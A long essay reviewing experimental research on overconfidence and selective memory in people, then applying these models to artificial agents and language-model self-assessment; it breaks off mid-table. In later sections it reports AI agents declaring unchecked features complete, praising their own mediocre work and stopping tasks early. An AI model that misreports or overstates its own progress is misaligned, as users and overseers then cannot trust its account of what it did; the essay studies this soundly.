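In *Managing Self-Confidence*, Möbius, Niederle and colleagues (2022) had people take an intelligence test and state how likely they were to have scored in the top half. They then gave each person hints that were right three times out of four. Someone who starts at 50% should move to 75% after a good hint and to 25% after a bad one. Participants moved too little in both directions and gave substantially more weight to good hints than to bad ones. Both errors were much smaller when some of the same people estimated a robot's chances instead of their own, which suggests that they wanted to think well of themselves.

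The experiment also tested whether people correct for such biases when making a decision. Outside changes to people's confidence affected whether they entered a competition, and the effect was about as large for more biased people as for less biased ones. So people apparently don't correct for their biases. Compte and Postlewaite's case for overconfident forecasts depends on something like this being true.

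In *Good news and bad news are still news*, Coutts (2018) ran a similar test with more comparisons. He asked 326 students in New York about four events: two dice rolls, whether they had correctly guessed the temperature on a past day, and whether they had scored in the top 15% on a quiz. About 30% of the students judged another participant's quiz score instead of their own. For each event, a student had a 50% chance of drawing a token that paid $80 if the event had occurred. Students then received three hints about each event, and each hint had a two-in-three chance of being right.

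The table uses his estimates to work out how someone who starts at 50% would respond to a single hint.

| | Belief after a "yes" | Belief after a "no" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct reasoning | 67% | 33% |
| Events with money or pride at stake | 60% | 37% |
| Events with nothing at stake | 60% | 36% |
| Own quiz score | 60% | 36% |
| Another person's quiz score | 62% | 38% |
| A roll of four dice | 57% | 35% |

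These students gave more weight to bad news than to good news about the quiz. They were even more lopsided about dice, where the news was neither good nor bad and pride plays no part, so the two quiz rows alone don't show that people are hard on themselves.

Coutts suggests that people give too little weight to whichever kind of hint they have seen less of. In the last round, students with one "yes" and two "no" hints gave a "yes" about 31% of its proper weight and a "no" about 97%. For students with two "yes" hints and one "no", the figures were 86% for a "yes" and 56% for a "no". Most of his events were unlikely, so 63% of all hints were "no". Underweighting the rarer kind of hint could explain why studies with mostly bad hints find that bad news counts for more, but not why Möbius and colleagues, whose hints were balanced on average, found that good news counts for more.

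Other results conflict too. Eil and Rao (2011) found that people responded more to good news about their intelligence and looks, while Ertac (2011) found that they responded more to bad news about their performance. Barron (2021) found no difference when the news was about a draw from an urn that could win people money, and no sizeable group who consistently favoured good news. Sharot and colleagues (2011) found that people revised their estimates of risks such as Alzheimer's disease more after good news than after bad, but critics argue that people who reason correctly could produce the same pattern.

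Kozakiewicz attributes some of the disagreement to poor comparison groups, and some to researchers failing to account for when participants would learn the truth. In her own experiment, she compared real feedback on an IQ test with hypothetical feedback and found a strong bias towards good news when the feedback was real. This seems a good comparison, since people have little reason to be upset by a hypothetical bad result.

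The way Möbius and Coutts measured beliefs also has a problem. Stating a higher belief makes it more likely that the participant's prize will depend on her own performance and not on a random draw. Benoît, Dubra and Romagnoli (2019), in *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters*, point out that people may like betting on themselves and so state more confidence than they have. That would mostly distort the measured level of confidence, and probably matters less for how confidence responds to news.

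People probably favor good news about themselves in some settings, but the effect is too inconsistent to explain lasting overconfidence on its own.

### What people remember a month later

The evidence for selective memory is stronger. Zimmermann (2019), in *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs*, gave students in Bonn a ten-puzzle IQ test and put them in groups of ten. He then told each student whether they had ranked above or below each of three randomly chosen members of their group, so two students with the same rank could hear different news by chance. Some students were asked the same day to restate their chance of being in the top half, and others were asked a month later.

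| News | Change in stated chance, same day | Change in stated chance, one month later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good (ranked above at least two of the three) | +10.8 points | +11.1 points |
| Bad (ranked above one or none) | −14.2 points | −3.8 points |

The effect of good news on confidence lasted, while the effect of bad news mostly wore off. Among 52 students who received no feedback, average confidence was the same after a month as before, so confidence doesn't just drift upwards with time.

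About 48% of the students who received feedback got good news. Averaged over everyone, then, confidence was roughly 2 points lower just after the feedback but roughly 3 points higher a month later. People who fully allowed for their own forgetting shouldn't gain confidence this way, especially if they started out overconfident, as these students did. The result fits the version of the memory game in which people only partly allow for their forgetting.

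Another 118 students tried to recall their feedback a month later and earned €2 if they were right. All but one of the students in this treatment had remembered it correctly about 20 minutes after receiving it. After a month, 91% of those with good news recalled it correctly, compared with 50% of those with bad news. A quarter of the students with bad news chose the answer "I don't recall", although there was no penalty for guessing wrong. Those who misremembered bad news tended to recall a better result than they had received, which Bénabou and Tirole's scientist can't do, because she can lose a memory but not invent one.

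People seem to avoid thinking about bad results but can still retrieve them if they have a good enough reason. Students with bad news were nearly seven times as likely to choose "I don't recall" as those with good news. Zimmermann also found that a much larger payment improved recall, which it couldn't have done if the memories were gone. Overconfidence could explain part of the pattern without any wish to forget. People who had lost the memory and guessed from their general opinion of themselves would guess that they had done well, and would be right more often if they had. But this wouldn't explain why students with bad news were more likely to choose "I don't recall".

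Similar biases appear outside the laboratory. Liu and Wang, in *The Malleability of Motivated Beliefs*, found that students about to choose schools overstated their past exam scores. The error was larger when they had done badly, when the score mattered more to their self-image and when the score was easier to distort. Huffman, Raymond and Shvets (2022) found that managers who remained overconfident about their performance also misremembered their past results. Like the experienced debaters, these managers presumably don't fully allow for their own forgetting.

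### Choosing not to know

People can also choose feedback that makes bad news less clear. In Castagnetti and Schmacker (2019), *Protecting the Ego*, participants estimated their chance of being in the top half of a ranking and chose what kind of feedback to receive. The ranking depended on an IQ test for some and on a random number for others. When it depended on IQ, people preferred less informative feedback, as well as feedback that made a bad result less conspicuous.

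A present-biased person might prefer less information, because ignorance can protect her motivation. It is harder to see why she would prefer bad news to be inconspicuous, since in the model of strategic ignorance she reasons correctly about whatever she learns, however conspicuous it is. Castagnetti and Schmacker suggest that people choose inconspicuous bad news because it is easier to misread in a flattering way.

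Avoidance has much larger consequences for people at risk of Huntington disease. The disease is fatal, and someone with an affected parent typically has an even chance of inheriting it. A genetic test can show whether they have. Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013) found that people at risk were optimistic before testing but reluctant to take the test, especially if their risk was low. Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, caution that such data can't establish whether wishful thinking caused the optimism, or whether people wanted to avoid anxiety.

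Oster and her co-authors titled their study *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, after Brunnermeier and Parker's theory. The optimism fits that theory well, but the reluctance to get tested fits only with the extra assumption that people realise the test could spoil their hopes. The willpower model could also explain why people at low risk are more reluctant, if a bad result would discourage them from projects that were still worth doing, because more confident people would then have more motivation to lose.

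### Fear and wishful thinking

In five experiments with 1,714 people, Engelmann and colleagues studied the comfort a belief gives separately from its other uses. In the first, participants saw one of two patterns on a screen and could earn a bonus for identifying it. One pattern meant a one-in-three chance of a mild electric shock within the next eight seconds. Their answer had no effect on the shock, so they did best by reporting what they saw.

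The researchers measured wishful thinking as the difference in accuracy between safe and threatening patterns. For example, someone who correctly identified 80% of the safe patterns and 70% of the threatening ones would score 10. On average, participants were significantly less accurate about threatening patterns, in this experiment and in three others that replaced the shock with a loss of money. The bias was larger when the patterns were harder to tell apart. It also differed between people but stayed fairly stable for each person, which suggests that some people are more prone to it.

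In the fifth experiment, the researchers presented the money at stake as either a possible loss or a possible gain. Wishful thinking appeared again with losses but disappeared with gains, where people were somewhat pessimistic.

This may explain why earlier laboratory studies disagreed, since nearly all of them gave people something to hope for rather than something to fear. Coutts offered his students a chance to win $80, and Barron's participants could win money from their urns. Mayraz found wishful thinking in a study of this kind in 2011, but Huseynov, Taylor and Martinez (2022) found pessimism when they tried to replicate it.

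The theories don't predict that gains and losses would affect beliefs differently. In Mayraz's formula, only the difference between the two payoffs matters, so gaining $10 instead of nothing should bend a belief exactly as much as losing nothing instead of $10. Brunnermeier and Parker's theory also treats the two cases the same, as long as people end up with the same money. But the results suggest that people bend their beliefs more to escape fear than to enjoy hope. A person who overrates her chance of winning a grant is mostly hoping for a gain, so these experiments support the anticipation model of overconfidence only indirectly.

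### Whether higher stakes make people more realistic

If people hold a belief because it is pleasant, and weigh that pleasure against the harm from mistakes, they should become more realistic when mistakes do more harm. Engelmann and colleagues tested this by raising the bonus for a correct answer, in some cases by a factor of 200. With larger bonuses, people in the first three experiments took longer to answer and reported concentrating harder, but they were neither more accurate nor less wishful. Larger monetary losses made people more anxious and gave them more to gain from a comforting belief, but did not clearly change their wishful thinking.

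In the fourth experiment, participants could study each pattern for as long as they liked, and a higher bonus did reduce wishful thinking, specifically among those who put in more effort and became more accurate. The bonus seems to have worked by getting people to look more carefully, which made it harder for them to fool themselves.

Zimmermann found something similar with memory. In one treatment, he announced just after the feedback that students would estimate their rank again in a month and that their earnings would depend on accuracy. Bad news had a significantly larger effect on the later beliefs of these students. The announcement more likely worked by giving them a reason to keep the feedback in mind than by making them weigh the cost of a mistake. Under the scoring rule in his main experiment, a student who overstated her chance by 10 points would lose only 2 cents on average.

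Payments for accuracy generally have this weakness. Under Coutts's method, a student who overstates her chance by x loses ax²/2 on average, where a is the prize for accuracy. The same formula applied to the lawyer who accepted too many cases. When Coutts raised the prize from $3 to $20, the average cost of a 10-point exaggeration rose only from 1.5 cents to 10 cents.

His experiment does test Brunnermeier and Parker's theory in a different way. Suppose a student holds an $80 token for a roll of dice that has an 11% chance of success. If she convinces herself that success is certain, she can look forward to another $71, while her exaggeration costs her about $8 even with the largest accuracy prize. If she values money in proportion to its amount, the theory predicts that she will be certain, even if anticipation makes up only a fifth of her well-being. Students' initial beliefs averaged 36%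 across all the events, which occurred about 15% of the time. But their beliefs differed only slightly between events with and without something at stake, so most of their optimism had little to do with hope.

These students became even more optimistic when accuracy paid more. One possible reason is that a student who states a high belief usually wins the accuracy prize only if the event has occurred, so a larger prize also gives her more reason to hope that it has. In a 2015 draft, Coutts took the result as support for theories in which self-deception has a direct mental cost, but he was more cautious in the published version. Simmons and Massey (2012) found that offering football fans up to $50 for accuracy didn't correct their excessive optimism about their own team either.

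The best evidence that high stakes make people realistic comes from the students who overstated their past scores. They had to estimate their entrance exam results before choosing schools, so a wrong estimate could lead them to choose badly. Liu and Wang found that these estimates were accurate on average. The students still relied on their flattering memories, so something else must have pulled their estimates down. This is close to what the optimal expectations model predicts. But the students would also soon learn their real scores, and people may lower their expectations to avoid disappointment even when no decision depends on them.

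These studies suggest that paying people for accuracy helps when they can look harder or search their memories, but does little when they can't. The school choices are an exception, and far more was at stake in them than a laboratory payment.

### Pleasure, persuasion and motivation

A person might hold a flattering belief because it motivates her to work, because it feels good, or because it helps her persuade others. Most experiments on confidence allow for more than one of these motives. Zimmermann acknowledges that his students could have had any of them. Intelligence matters for studying, most people like to think they have it, and they may want to impress others with it.

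Schwardmann and van der Weele studied persuasion and, according to Zimmermann, showed that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others more effectively, and that this works. The finding supports the older explanation of overconfidence, in which the benefit comes from its effect on other people. Islam (2021) also points to a social motive. People deciding whether to visit a coffee shop during the pandemic distorted their beliefs about the risk to others but not about the risk to themselves, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they were trying to calm their own fears.

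The table compares the experiments by which motives they leave open.

| Experiment | Could the belief motivate useful work? | Would it feel better? | Is there anyone to persuade? | Bias found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Engelmann and colleagues, shocks and losses | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Engelmann and colleagues, gains | No | Yes | No | No, pessimism instead |
| Barron, urns | No | Yes | No | No |
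| Zimmermann, IQ ranks | Possibly | Yes | Possibly | Yes, in memory |
| Schwardmann and van der Weele | Possibly | Yes | Yes | Yes |

When people are afraid, the desire for comfort is enough to bias their beliefs, and an audience can increase self-deception. None of these experiments isolates motivation as a reason for overconfidence, so they don't show that people become overconfident to get themselves to work.

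Part of the difficulty is theoretical. Salonia (2025), in *Identifying Belief-dependent Preferences*, argues that existing theories don't let an observer separate what people believe from what they would like to believe. He proposes watching how people choose between packages that combine information with later options. In one proposed experiment, a person can give some money to someone else, and can first learn how much of the gift will arrive. She can also commit in advance to a gift for each possible answer. If she wants the information together with the commitment, she presumably expects to misread the answer and act on her misreading.

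Commitment could also help to distinguish willpower from pleasure as reasons for avoiding feedback. In the earlier example, the scientist with the narrow range of estimates lost 0.0075 by asking her frank colleague about her chances, because the answer might discourage her from worthwhile work. If she could first commit to writing the application whenever her chance was above 0.3, asking would gain her 0.0025. Someone who avoids feedback to protect her motivation should accept it once she can commit herself, while someone who avoids it because bad news is painful should still refuse, since commitment doesn't make the news less painful.

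Zimmermann's design could also be adapted to compare tasks in which ability and effort are complements with tasks in which they are substitutes. Suppose his students knew they would take a second test after a month and could practise for it. One group would earn money for every correct answer, on a test where practice helps able students most. The other group would win a prize for reaching a low pass mark. Strong students in the second group should tend to forget good news if they use their memories to manage their motivation, but not if they just want to feel clever or impress others. Announcing the second test would probably reduce forgetting in both groups, as Zimmermann's announcement did, so the study would need a large sample to detect the difference.

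## What would have to be true of an artificial agent for each reason to apply

The designer of an artificial agent can often choose its equivalents of impatience, nervousness and enjoyment of hope, which the people in these experiments couldn't choose for themselves. The designer should therefore check whether the agent has the feature that makes overconfidence useful and, if so, whether she can remove it directly. Biasing the agent's beliefs makes sense only if that is easier than removing the feature.

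### Agents that stick to their plans

Many artificial agents are reinforcement learners, which learn by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as possible over time. Designers normally make such an agent discount rewards by the same factor, γ, for each step of delay. This factor plays the role of δ in the willpower model. The agent's β is 1, so it keeps to the plans it made earlier and has no weak willpower for overconfidence to offset.

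Other ways of discounting bring the conflict back. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) describes an agent that buys a gym membership in order to exercise, then prefers to go home once it has paid. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) shows that if an agent discounts rewards only by how far in the future they are, only a constant rate rules out such reversals.

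In their worst case, an agent can collect a prize once, and the prize grows from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on while it waits. An agent that looks only two steps ahead always sees a larger prize one step away, so it waits forever and gets nothing. An agent with a discount factor of γ = 0.9 takes the prize of 3/4 at the third step.

Overconfidence wouldn't help the short-sighted agent. If it overrated its chance of collecting the prize, both the present prize and the next one would look better by the same proportion, so it would still wait. Programs that play games by looking a fixed number of moves ahead have the same kind of horizon. Lattimore and Hutter think these programs rarely get into serious trouble, presumably because few games reward waiting in this way.

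The direct fix is to measure every delay from one fixed date, such as the agent's start, instead of from the present. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, built an agent that discounts as people seem to, so that a reward t steps away counts for 1/(1 + kt) of its full value. With k = 1, the agent prefers a reward of 1 now to 1.1 one step later, but prefers 1.1 after 366 steps to 1 after 365. Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, point out that this agent's rule for choosing ignored how much time had passed, so it couldn't keep to its original plan. Their version, which takes elapsed time into account, learned faster and collected more reward, including on Atari video games. The improvement did not depend on the agent's beliefs about its own ability.

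An agent can also be consistent but too impatient for its designer. Suppose a task gives a reward of −0.3 now and a 0.35 chance of a reward of 1 after three steps. If the designer doesn't care about the delay, the task is worth 0.05 to her. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the agent values the chance of the later reward at about 0.26, so it refuses the task.

She could move γ closer to 1, but Moghimi and colleagues note that this can make training slow and unstable, so another remedy might be easier. Inflated confidence is a poor remedy because the exaggeration has to grow with the delay. The agent would have to multiply its estimated chance of success by 1.37 to offset three steps of discounting. Ten steps would require a factor of 2.87, which would raise an estimate of 0.35 to certainty.

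### Flattery compared with repair

Suppose an agent has the scientist's β of 0.75 and her threshold of 0.4, so it turns down a task that costs 0.3 now and has a 0.35 chance of earning 1 later. Raising its belief about that chance to 0.35/0.75, or about 0.467, leads it to accept the task, which is the right decision.

Now suppose a helper is available that costs the same and has a 0.42 chance of success. The agent thinks its own chance is 0.467, so it does the task itself.

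| Agent | Result when alone | Result when a helper is available |
| --- | --- | --- |
| β = 0.75, accurate belief | Does nothing: 0 | Uses the helper: 0.12 |
| β = 0.75, belief raised to 0.467 | Does the task: 0.05 | Does the task: 0.05 |
| β corrected to 1, accurate belief | Does the task: 0.05 | Uses the helper: 0.12 |

The agent loses 0.07 by refusing the helper. If a helper is available more than about 42% of the time, an agent with weak willpower does better with an accurate belief than with an inflated one. With β corrected, the agent makes both decisions correctly.

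A smaller exaggeration would also work with these exact numbers. An agent with a belief of 0.41 does the task when alone and still prefers the helper. But if the cost were 0.34, the task would still be worth doing, and the agent would need a belief above 0.45 to do it.

The designer could instead inflate every estimate by a third, including the helper's. The agent would then rank the two options correctly, but raising the reward for success from 1 to 1.33 would have the same effect. Raising the reward is better because the agent can still truthfully tell a user that its chance of success is 35%.

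In a large neural network, β may not be a number that anyone can look up and change. That makes correcting it harder but doesn't obviously favour the biased belief, since training a network to overrate itself also takes work. If an agent follows written instructions, the easiest way to bias it is to tell it that it is very good at the task. Telling it to attempt any task whose expected benefit exceeds its cost would be just as easy, and I see no reason to try exaggerating its ability first.

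A designer who wants a confident agent should also choose carefully what the agent is confident about. Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan (2016), in *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias*, study planners that know their own present bias, underestimate it or overestimate it. Suppose a task takes 1 unit of effort today and 20% more with each day of delay, it must be done within 20 days, and the planner gives future effort 0.75 times the weight of present effort (β = 0.75). A planner that expects to have no present bias tomorrow puts the task off every day and eventually spends about 38 units of effort. A planner that knows its bias spends at most 1.2.

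Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the pattern is general. When a planner is trying to keep costs down, underestimating its bias can multiply the cost by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task, while overestimating it does only bounded harm. When a planner is trying to collect rewards, one that ignores its bias has the better guarantee. They also show that removing a small share of the options can greatly help planners that know their bias. Software designers can do this easily, for instance by preventing an agent from dropping a task it has started.

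### Optimistic estimates that pay for exploration

Inflated estimates can also get a machine learning agent to try options it would otherwise ignore. Suppose an agent chooses repeatedly between machine A, which always pays 0.6, and machine B, which always pays 0.9. Machines of this kind pay 0.5 on average, so the agent starts with an estimate of 0.5 for each. After each try, it moves its estimate for that machine halfway towards the payout. It tries A first, which raises its estimate of A to 0.55, and it never tries B because its estimate of B is still 0.5.

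If the agent starts with an estimate of 1 for both machines, its estimate of A falls to 0.8 after one try. It then tries B, and its estimate of B falls to 0.95 and later settles at 0.9. The agent stays with B from then on.

Optimistic starting estimates can greatly reduce the time needed to find a goal that is hard to reach. Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, notes that this time can grow exponentially with the size of the problem if a learner's starting estimates are too low, but grows only polynomially if they are optimistic and its actions have predictable results. For example, suppose a goal is 20 correct moves away, each move is a choice between two directions, and every mistake sends the agent back to the start. An agent that moves at random needs about two million moves on average to reach the goal.

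A related method, often called optimism in the face of uncertainty, keeps the estimate accurate and adds a bonus when choosing. The agent picks the option with the highest value of

Q + c√(ln t / N)

where Q is the average payment so far, t is the number of choices made, N is the number of times it has tried this option and c sets the size of the bonus. With c = 1, an option that has paid 0.9 on average over 96 tries scores 1.12 after 100 choices. One that has paid 0.5 over 4 tries scores 1.57, so the agent tries it again.

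These methods offset a flaw in the agent, which takes whatever looks best now and gives no weight to what it could learn. An agent that calculated the value of information exactly could start with accurate estimates and still try machine B. That calculation is feasible only for fairly simple problems, so the biased estimate is often the more practical remedy here.

The resemblance to the economic models is limited. The agent is optimistic about its options, not specifically about its own ability. Its optimism helps by leading it to collect evidence, whereas the present-biased scientist sometimes protected her confidence by avoiding evidence. The optimism also fades as the agent tries each option, while the nervous lawyer's overconfidence lasted her whole career. The bonus method doesn't require a false belief, since the agent can report Q and choose by the higher score.

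### Rewards that differ from the designer's goal

Wiewiora's main result is that inflating estimates can be equivalent to changing rewards. Let Φ(s) be the amount by which a designer raises the starting estimates in situation s. The learner then makes the same updates as one with ordinary starting estimates that receives an extra reward of

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

whenever it moves from s to s′. The proof assumes that both learners have the same experiences. They will also choose alike if their choices depend only on the differences between estimates. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions for equal effects on learning unrealistically strict.

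More generally, a designer can give an agent a reward that differs from her own goal. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested this with a simulated bird that looks for worms in three dead-end corridors. Whenever it eats a worm, another appears at the end of a different corridor. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible.

In one experiment, the bird could see a worm only after reaching it and couldn't remember which corridors it had already checked. Of the rewards the researchers tested, the one that led the bird to eat the most worms gave some weight to eating but much more to actions the bird hadn't taken recently.

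| Bird | Worms eaten in 200,000 steps |
| --- | --- |
| Rewarded only for eating | About 2 |
| Moves at random | About 1,200 |
| Rewarded for eating and for less recent actions | About 14,900 |
| Remembers where it has looked | About 23,100 |

In another experiment, the bird could see the worm but could plan only a limited number of steps ahead. The extra reward sometimes helped at least as much as two more steps of planning. The reward made no difference once the bird could plan eight steps ahead, which was enough to reach any worm.

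Like a compensating bias, the extra reward helps only because the bird is limited. But it changes what the bird pursues rather than what it believes, so the bird doesn't have to overrate its chance of finding a worm. Similarly, the agent with the helper could have received a higher reward and kept an accurate belief.

Singh, Lewis and colleagues compare the choice of rewards to evolution in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent could get food only by opening a closed box and eating at once. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first half of the agent's life. The best reward penalised hunger less when the agent opened boxes, so it practised on empty ones and was ready when the food appeared.

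The best rewards also included a small penalty for being hungry. Since the agent's starting estimates were close to zero, the penalty made anything it hadn't tried look better than it was, so it explored more. The change in reward therefore worked partly by making the agent's beliefs too optimistic.

Designed rewards have their own drawbacks. Some that Singh and colleagues tried made the agent open boxes even more often but left it too little time to eat. They also had to test 54,000 reward functions for a very simple world. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) presents a method that adjusts the reward while the agent is running, which avoids searching all the possibilities in advance.

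### When an agent's opinion of itself affects its work

The lawyer's doubts made her argue badly even when she wanted to argue well. An artificial agent would be in her position only if its estimate of its chances affected its work in a way it couldn't control. A typical chess program doesn't have this problem, because it can estimate its chance of winning at 20% and still calculate its next move as well as it would at 80%.

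Agents built on language models might be different, because a language model produces each piece of text from the text before it. If it writes that it will probably fail, that sentence becomes part of the input for what it writes next. This could make its work worse, but only measurements can show whether it does.

The AI company Anthropic has described a case that looks similar. Some language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025, began wrapping up their work too early when, by their own estimate, they were nearing the limit of their context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. *The model that learned to worry*, a blog post by fischerafael, reports that the software company Cognition saw the same behaviour and found that the model consistently underestimated how much room it had left.

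This case doesn't support overconfidence, because the model's belief was too pessimistic and an accurate one would have been better. The lawyer's case is different, since even an accurate memory of her losses made her perform worse. The performance model also doesn't apply to stopping early, because stopping is a decision and the performance model is about doing worse at something one has already decided to do.

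The case does show that a workaround can outlast the flaw it was built for. Anthropic's engineers dealt with the early stopping by regularly clearing the context window and starting a fresh agent with a summary of the work so far. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, the next model they tried, Claude Opus 4.5, didn't stop early, and the resets became "dead weight". Built-in overconfidence could also outlast its purpose, and it would then be harmful as well as useless.

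If confidence improved an agent's work, its designer could separate its forecasting from that work, as the law firm did by having one partner choose the cases and another argue them. Anthropic found that agents tend to praise their own work even when it is plainly mediocre, and that making a separate evaluator sceptical is much easier than making an agent critical of itself. In one test, a single agent built a video game that didn't respond to the controls, while a system with a separate planner and evaluator built a playable one. The full system cost more than 20 times as much.

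It may not be complete either. During a task, an agent must often decide whether to try again, ask for help or give up. If it works from a flattering view of itself, it can get these decisions wrong, just as in the decision to refuse the helper, even if someone else chose the task using an accurate forecast.

### Predictions that reward themselves

A reinforcement learner's value estimate is its prediction of the reward to come. A high estimate may look like hope, but in a standard learner it is not a benefit in itself. If V is the estimate for the present situation and V′ the estimate for the next one, the learner updates V by

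V ← V + α(r + γV′ − V)

where r is the reward it has just received and α sets how fast it learns. If V is too high, the term in brackets is negative on average and the estimate falls.

Predictions influence learning because the agent learns to favour actions that lead to situations where it predicts more reward. Singh and colleagues compare this to the way animals come to value anything that predicts food. But the agent doesn't add these predictions to its total reward. For the anticipation model to apply, a hopeful state would have to be good for the agent apart from any results, and it is an open question whether any artificial agent has such states.

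A designer could create something similar by paying an agent for its own predictions. Suppose it receives an outside reward of 1 at every step forever, and γ = 0.9. The correct estimate is 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10. Now add a bonus of k times its estimate for the next step. The agent learns to predict the bonus too, which raises the estimate, which raises the bonus. If k = 0.05, its estimate moves towards 10.5, then about 11, and finally settles at 20. In general, it settles at

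V = 1/(1 − γ − k)

| Bonus k | Estimate |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.02 | 12.5 |
| 0.05 | 20 |
| 0.08 | 50 |
| 0.10 or more | Grows without limit |

This is an inference from the update rule, not a published finding. The estimate of 20 correctly predicts the agent's total reward, including the bonuses, but is twice the outside reward alone. In this simple form, the bonus has the same effect as raising γ from 0.9 to 0.95, so it makes the agent more patient rather than more hopeful about any particular outcome.

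Wishful thinking would be more likely if training could change the estimate directly to earn a larger bonus. Only the harm from bad decisions would then tie the estimate to the evidence, and in Brunnermeier and Parker's theory that harm wasn't enough to stop the lawyer from becoming certain she would win. A designer who cares only about results has no reason to include such a bonus and can fix the problem by leaving it out.

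### Notes for the next run

Agents that work for hours or days often have to continue in a fresh context window, where their only memory of earlier work is the notes a previous run wrote. In 2025 Anthropic introduced a memory tool for keeping such notes. The earlier run resembles Self 0 in the memory game, who sees the bad report, and the later run resembles Self 1, who knows only what the record contains. This comparison is an inference, since Anthropic treats the notes as an engineering problem.

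Suppose an agent builds 20 parts of a program in one run, of which 14 work and 6 don't, and it records only half of the failures. In the next run, it finds 17 parts that look finished. If it accounts for how often earlier runs leave out failures, it will estimate an 82% chance (14/17) that any one of these parts works. If it treats the notes as complete, it will be certain that they all work.

Something like this does happen. *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, ericfode's summary of Anthropic's advice to developers, reports that agents often mark features as complete without checking that they work from start to finish. Later runs may see the existing progress and wrongly declare the whole project finished.

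This case differs from the memory game in two important ways. First, the scientist forgot bad reports because Self 1 would otherwise work too little. Two runs of the same agent with the same instructions normally have no such conflict over effort, so failures missing from the notes are more likely to come from careless checking than from a motive to encourage the next run. Second, flattering notes reduce effort here, because a run that thinks the work is finished has no reason to continue.

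One-sided notes could help an agent that gives up too easily. Suppose it reads that three attempts have failed and abandons a task that costs 0.3 and still has a 0.35 chance of earning 1. It might continue if the notes left out the failures, but it might then repeat them. If repeating them lowered its chance of success to 0.25, continuing would no longer be worthwhile. This problem doesn't arise in the memory game, where a bad report contained only news about the scientist's ability and forgetting it didn't make her worse at the task.

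Honest notes are also fairly easy to enforce. Developers can have agents keep a list of whether each feature has passed its tests, and AI Engineer (2026) describes a team that chose the file format for this list partly because of how its models treat such files. Anthropic's newer system keeps a log of everything that happened. The agent can add to the log but not rewrite it, and can look up any part of it in later runs. The log serves the same purpose as Darwin's rule of writing down inconvenient facts, but doesn't rely on the agent to follow the rule.

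## What is known about confidence and persistence in language models

Most language models that researchers have tested greatly overestimate how often they will succeed, even when their context includes their recent failures.

### How well agents predict their own success

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, most of which require changes to several files of a real program. Copies of each model estimated the chance of success at several points during the work and again after seeing the finished code.

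| Model | Tasks solved | Estimate 25% of the way through | 50% | 75% | Estimate after seeing the finished code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

Gemini's estimates averaged 99% before any work began. They fell as the work went on, but by about as much on attempts that succeeded as on attempts that failed. An agent that gave up whenever its estimate dropped below some level would therefore abandon good attempts almost as readily as bad ones.

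Telling the reviewing copy to look for bugs, instead of asking it whether the code was correct, lowered its estimates by up to 15 points. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates equally for good and bad code, so the new wording made it less confident but no better at telling the two apart.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found a different pattern on SWE-bench Verified, a related set of tasks. Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and GPT-4o was the only one of the ten models tested that became much less overconfident. The two studies used different models and tasks. Kaddour and colleagues also asked for signs of confusion in the unfinished work, which may have encouraged doubt.

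*Last Step Matters* (2026) reports that on long research tasks, stated confidence is a poor predictor of the outcome until near the end. At the final step, confidence was 15 points higher than earlier in the task if the answer was right and 6 points lower if it was wrong. Retrying finished work that had low final confidence was more effective than interrupting work in progress.

Barkan and colleagues found no general tendency for newer or larger models to predict their own success better, although Claude models did improve. None of these programming tests covers the strongest models of late 2026.

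### Overconfidence without a motive

Language models can make these errors without weak willpower, nerves or a desire to feel hopeful. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that training and tests reward models for guessing when they are uncertain. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If a right answer earns a point and anything else earns nothing, the model scores 60 by admitting what it doesn't know and about 70 by guessing. If each wrong answer also loses half a point, guessing lowers its average score to 55. Kalai and colleagues therefore want test makers to change how existing tests are scored.

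The incentive to guess explains confident wrong answers better than it explains inflated probabilities, because a model can give a guess as its answer and still assign it a low probability. Inflated probabilities may come from training on human ratings. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident answers, so this training rewards confidence whether or not the answer is right. This explanation is closer to the theory that people are overconfident in order to persuade others than to any of the three economic models.

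A model can also have useful information about its own uncertainty but express it in exaggerated form. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) found that the probabilities GPT-4o, a 2024 model, gave to its answers on factual questions separated right answers from wrong ones well but were much too extreme. For a question with two possible answers, the researchers' correction would lower a raw 99% to about 75%.

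### Telling a model that it is capable

Encouraging prompts had some success with early models. In *Boosting Self-Efficacy and Performance of Large Language Models via Verbal Efficacy Stimulations*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) added encouraging or critical sentences to the instructions for three of these models. One critical sentence warned that the user would be angry if the model made more mistakes. The table gives average accuracy on nine hard tasks.

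| Model | Plain instructions | With encouragement | With criticism |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 56.6% | 60.0% | 58.5% |
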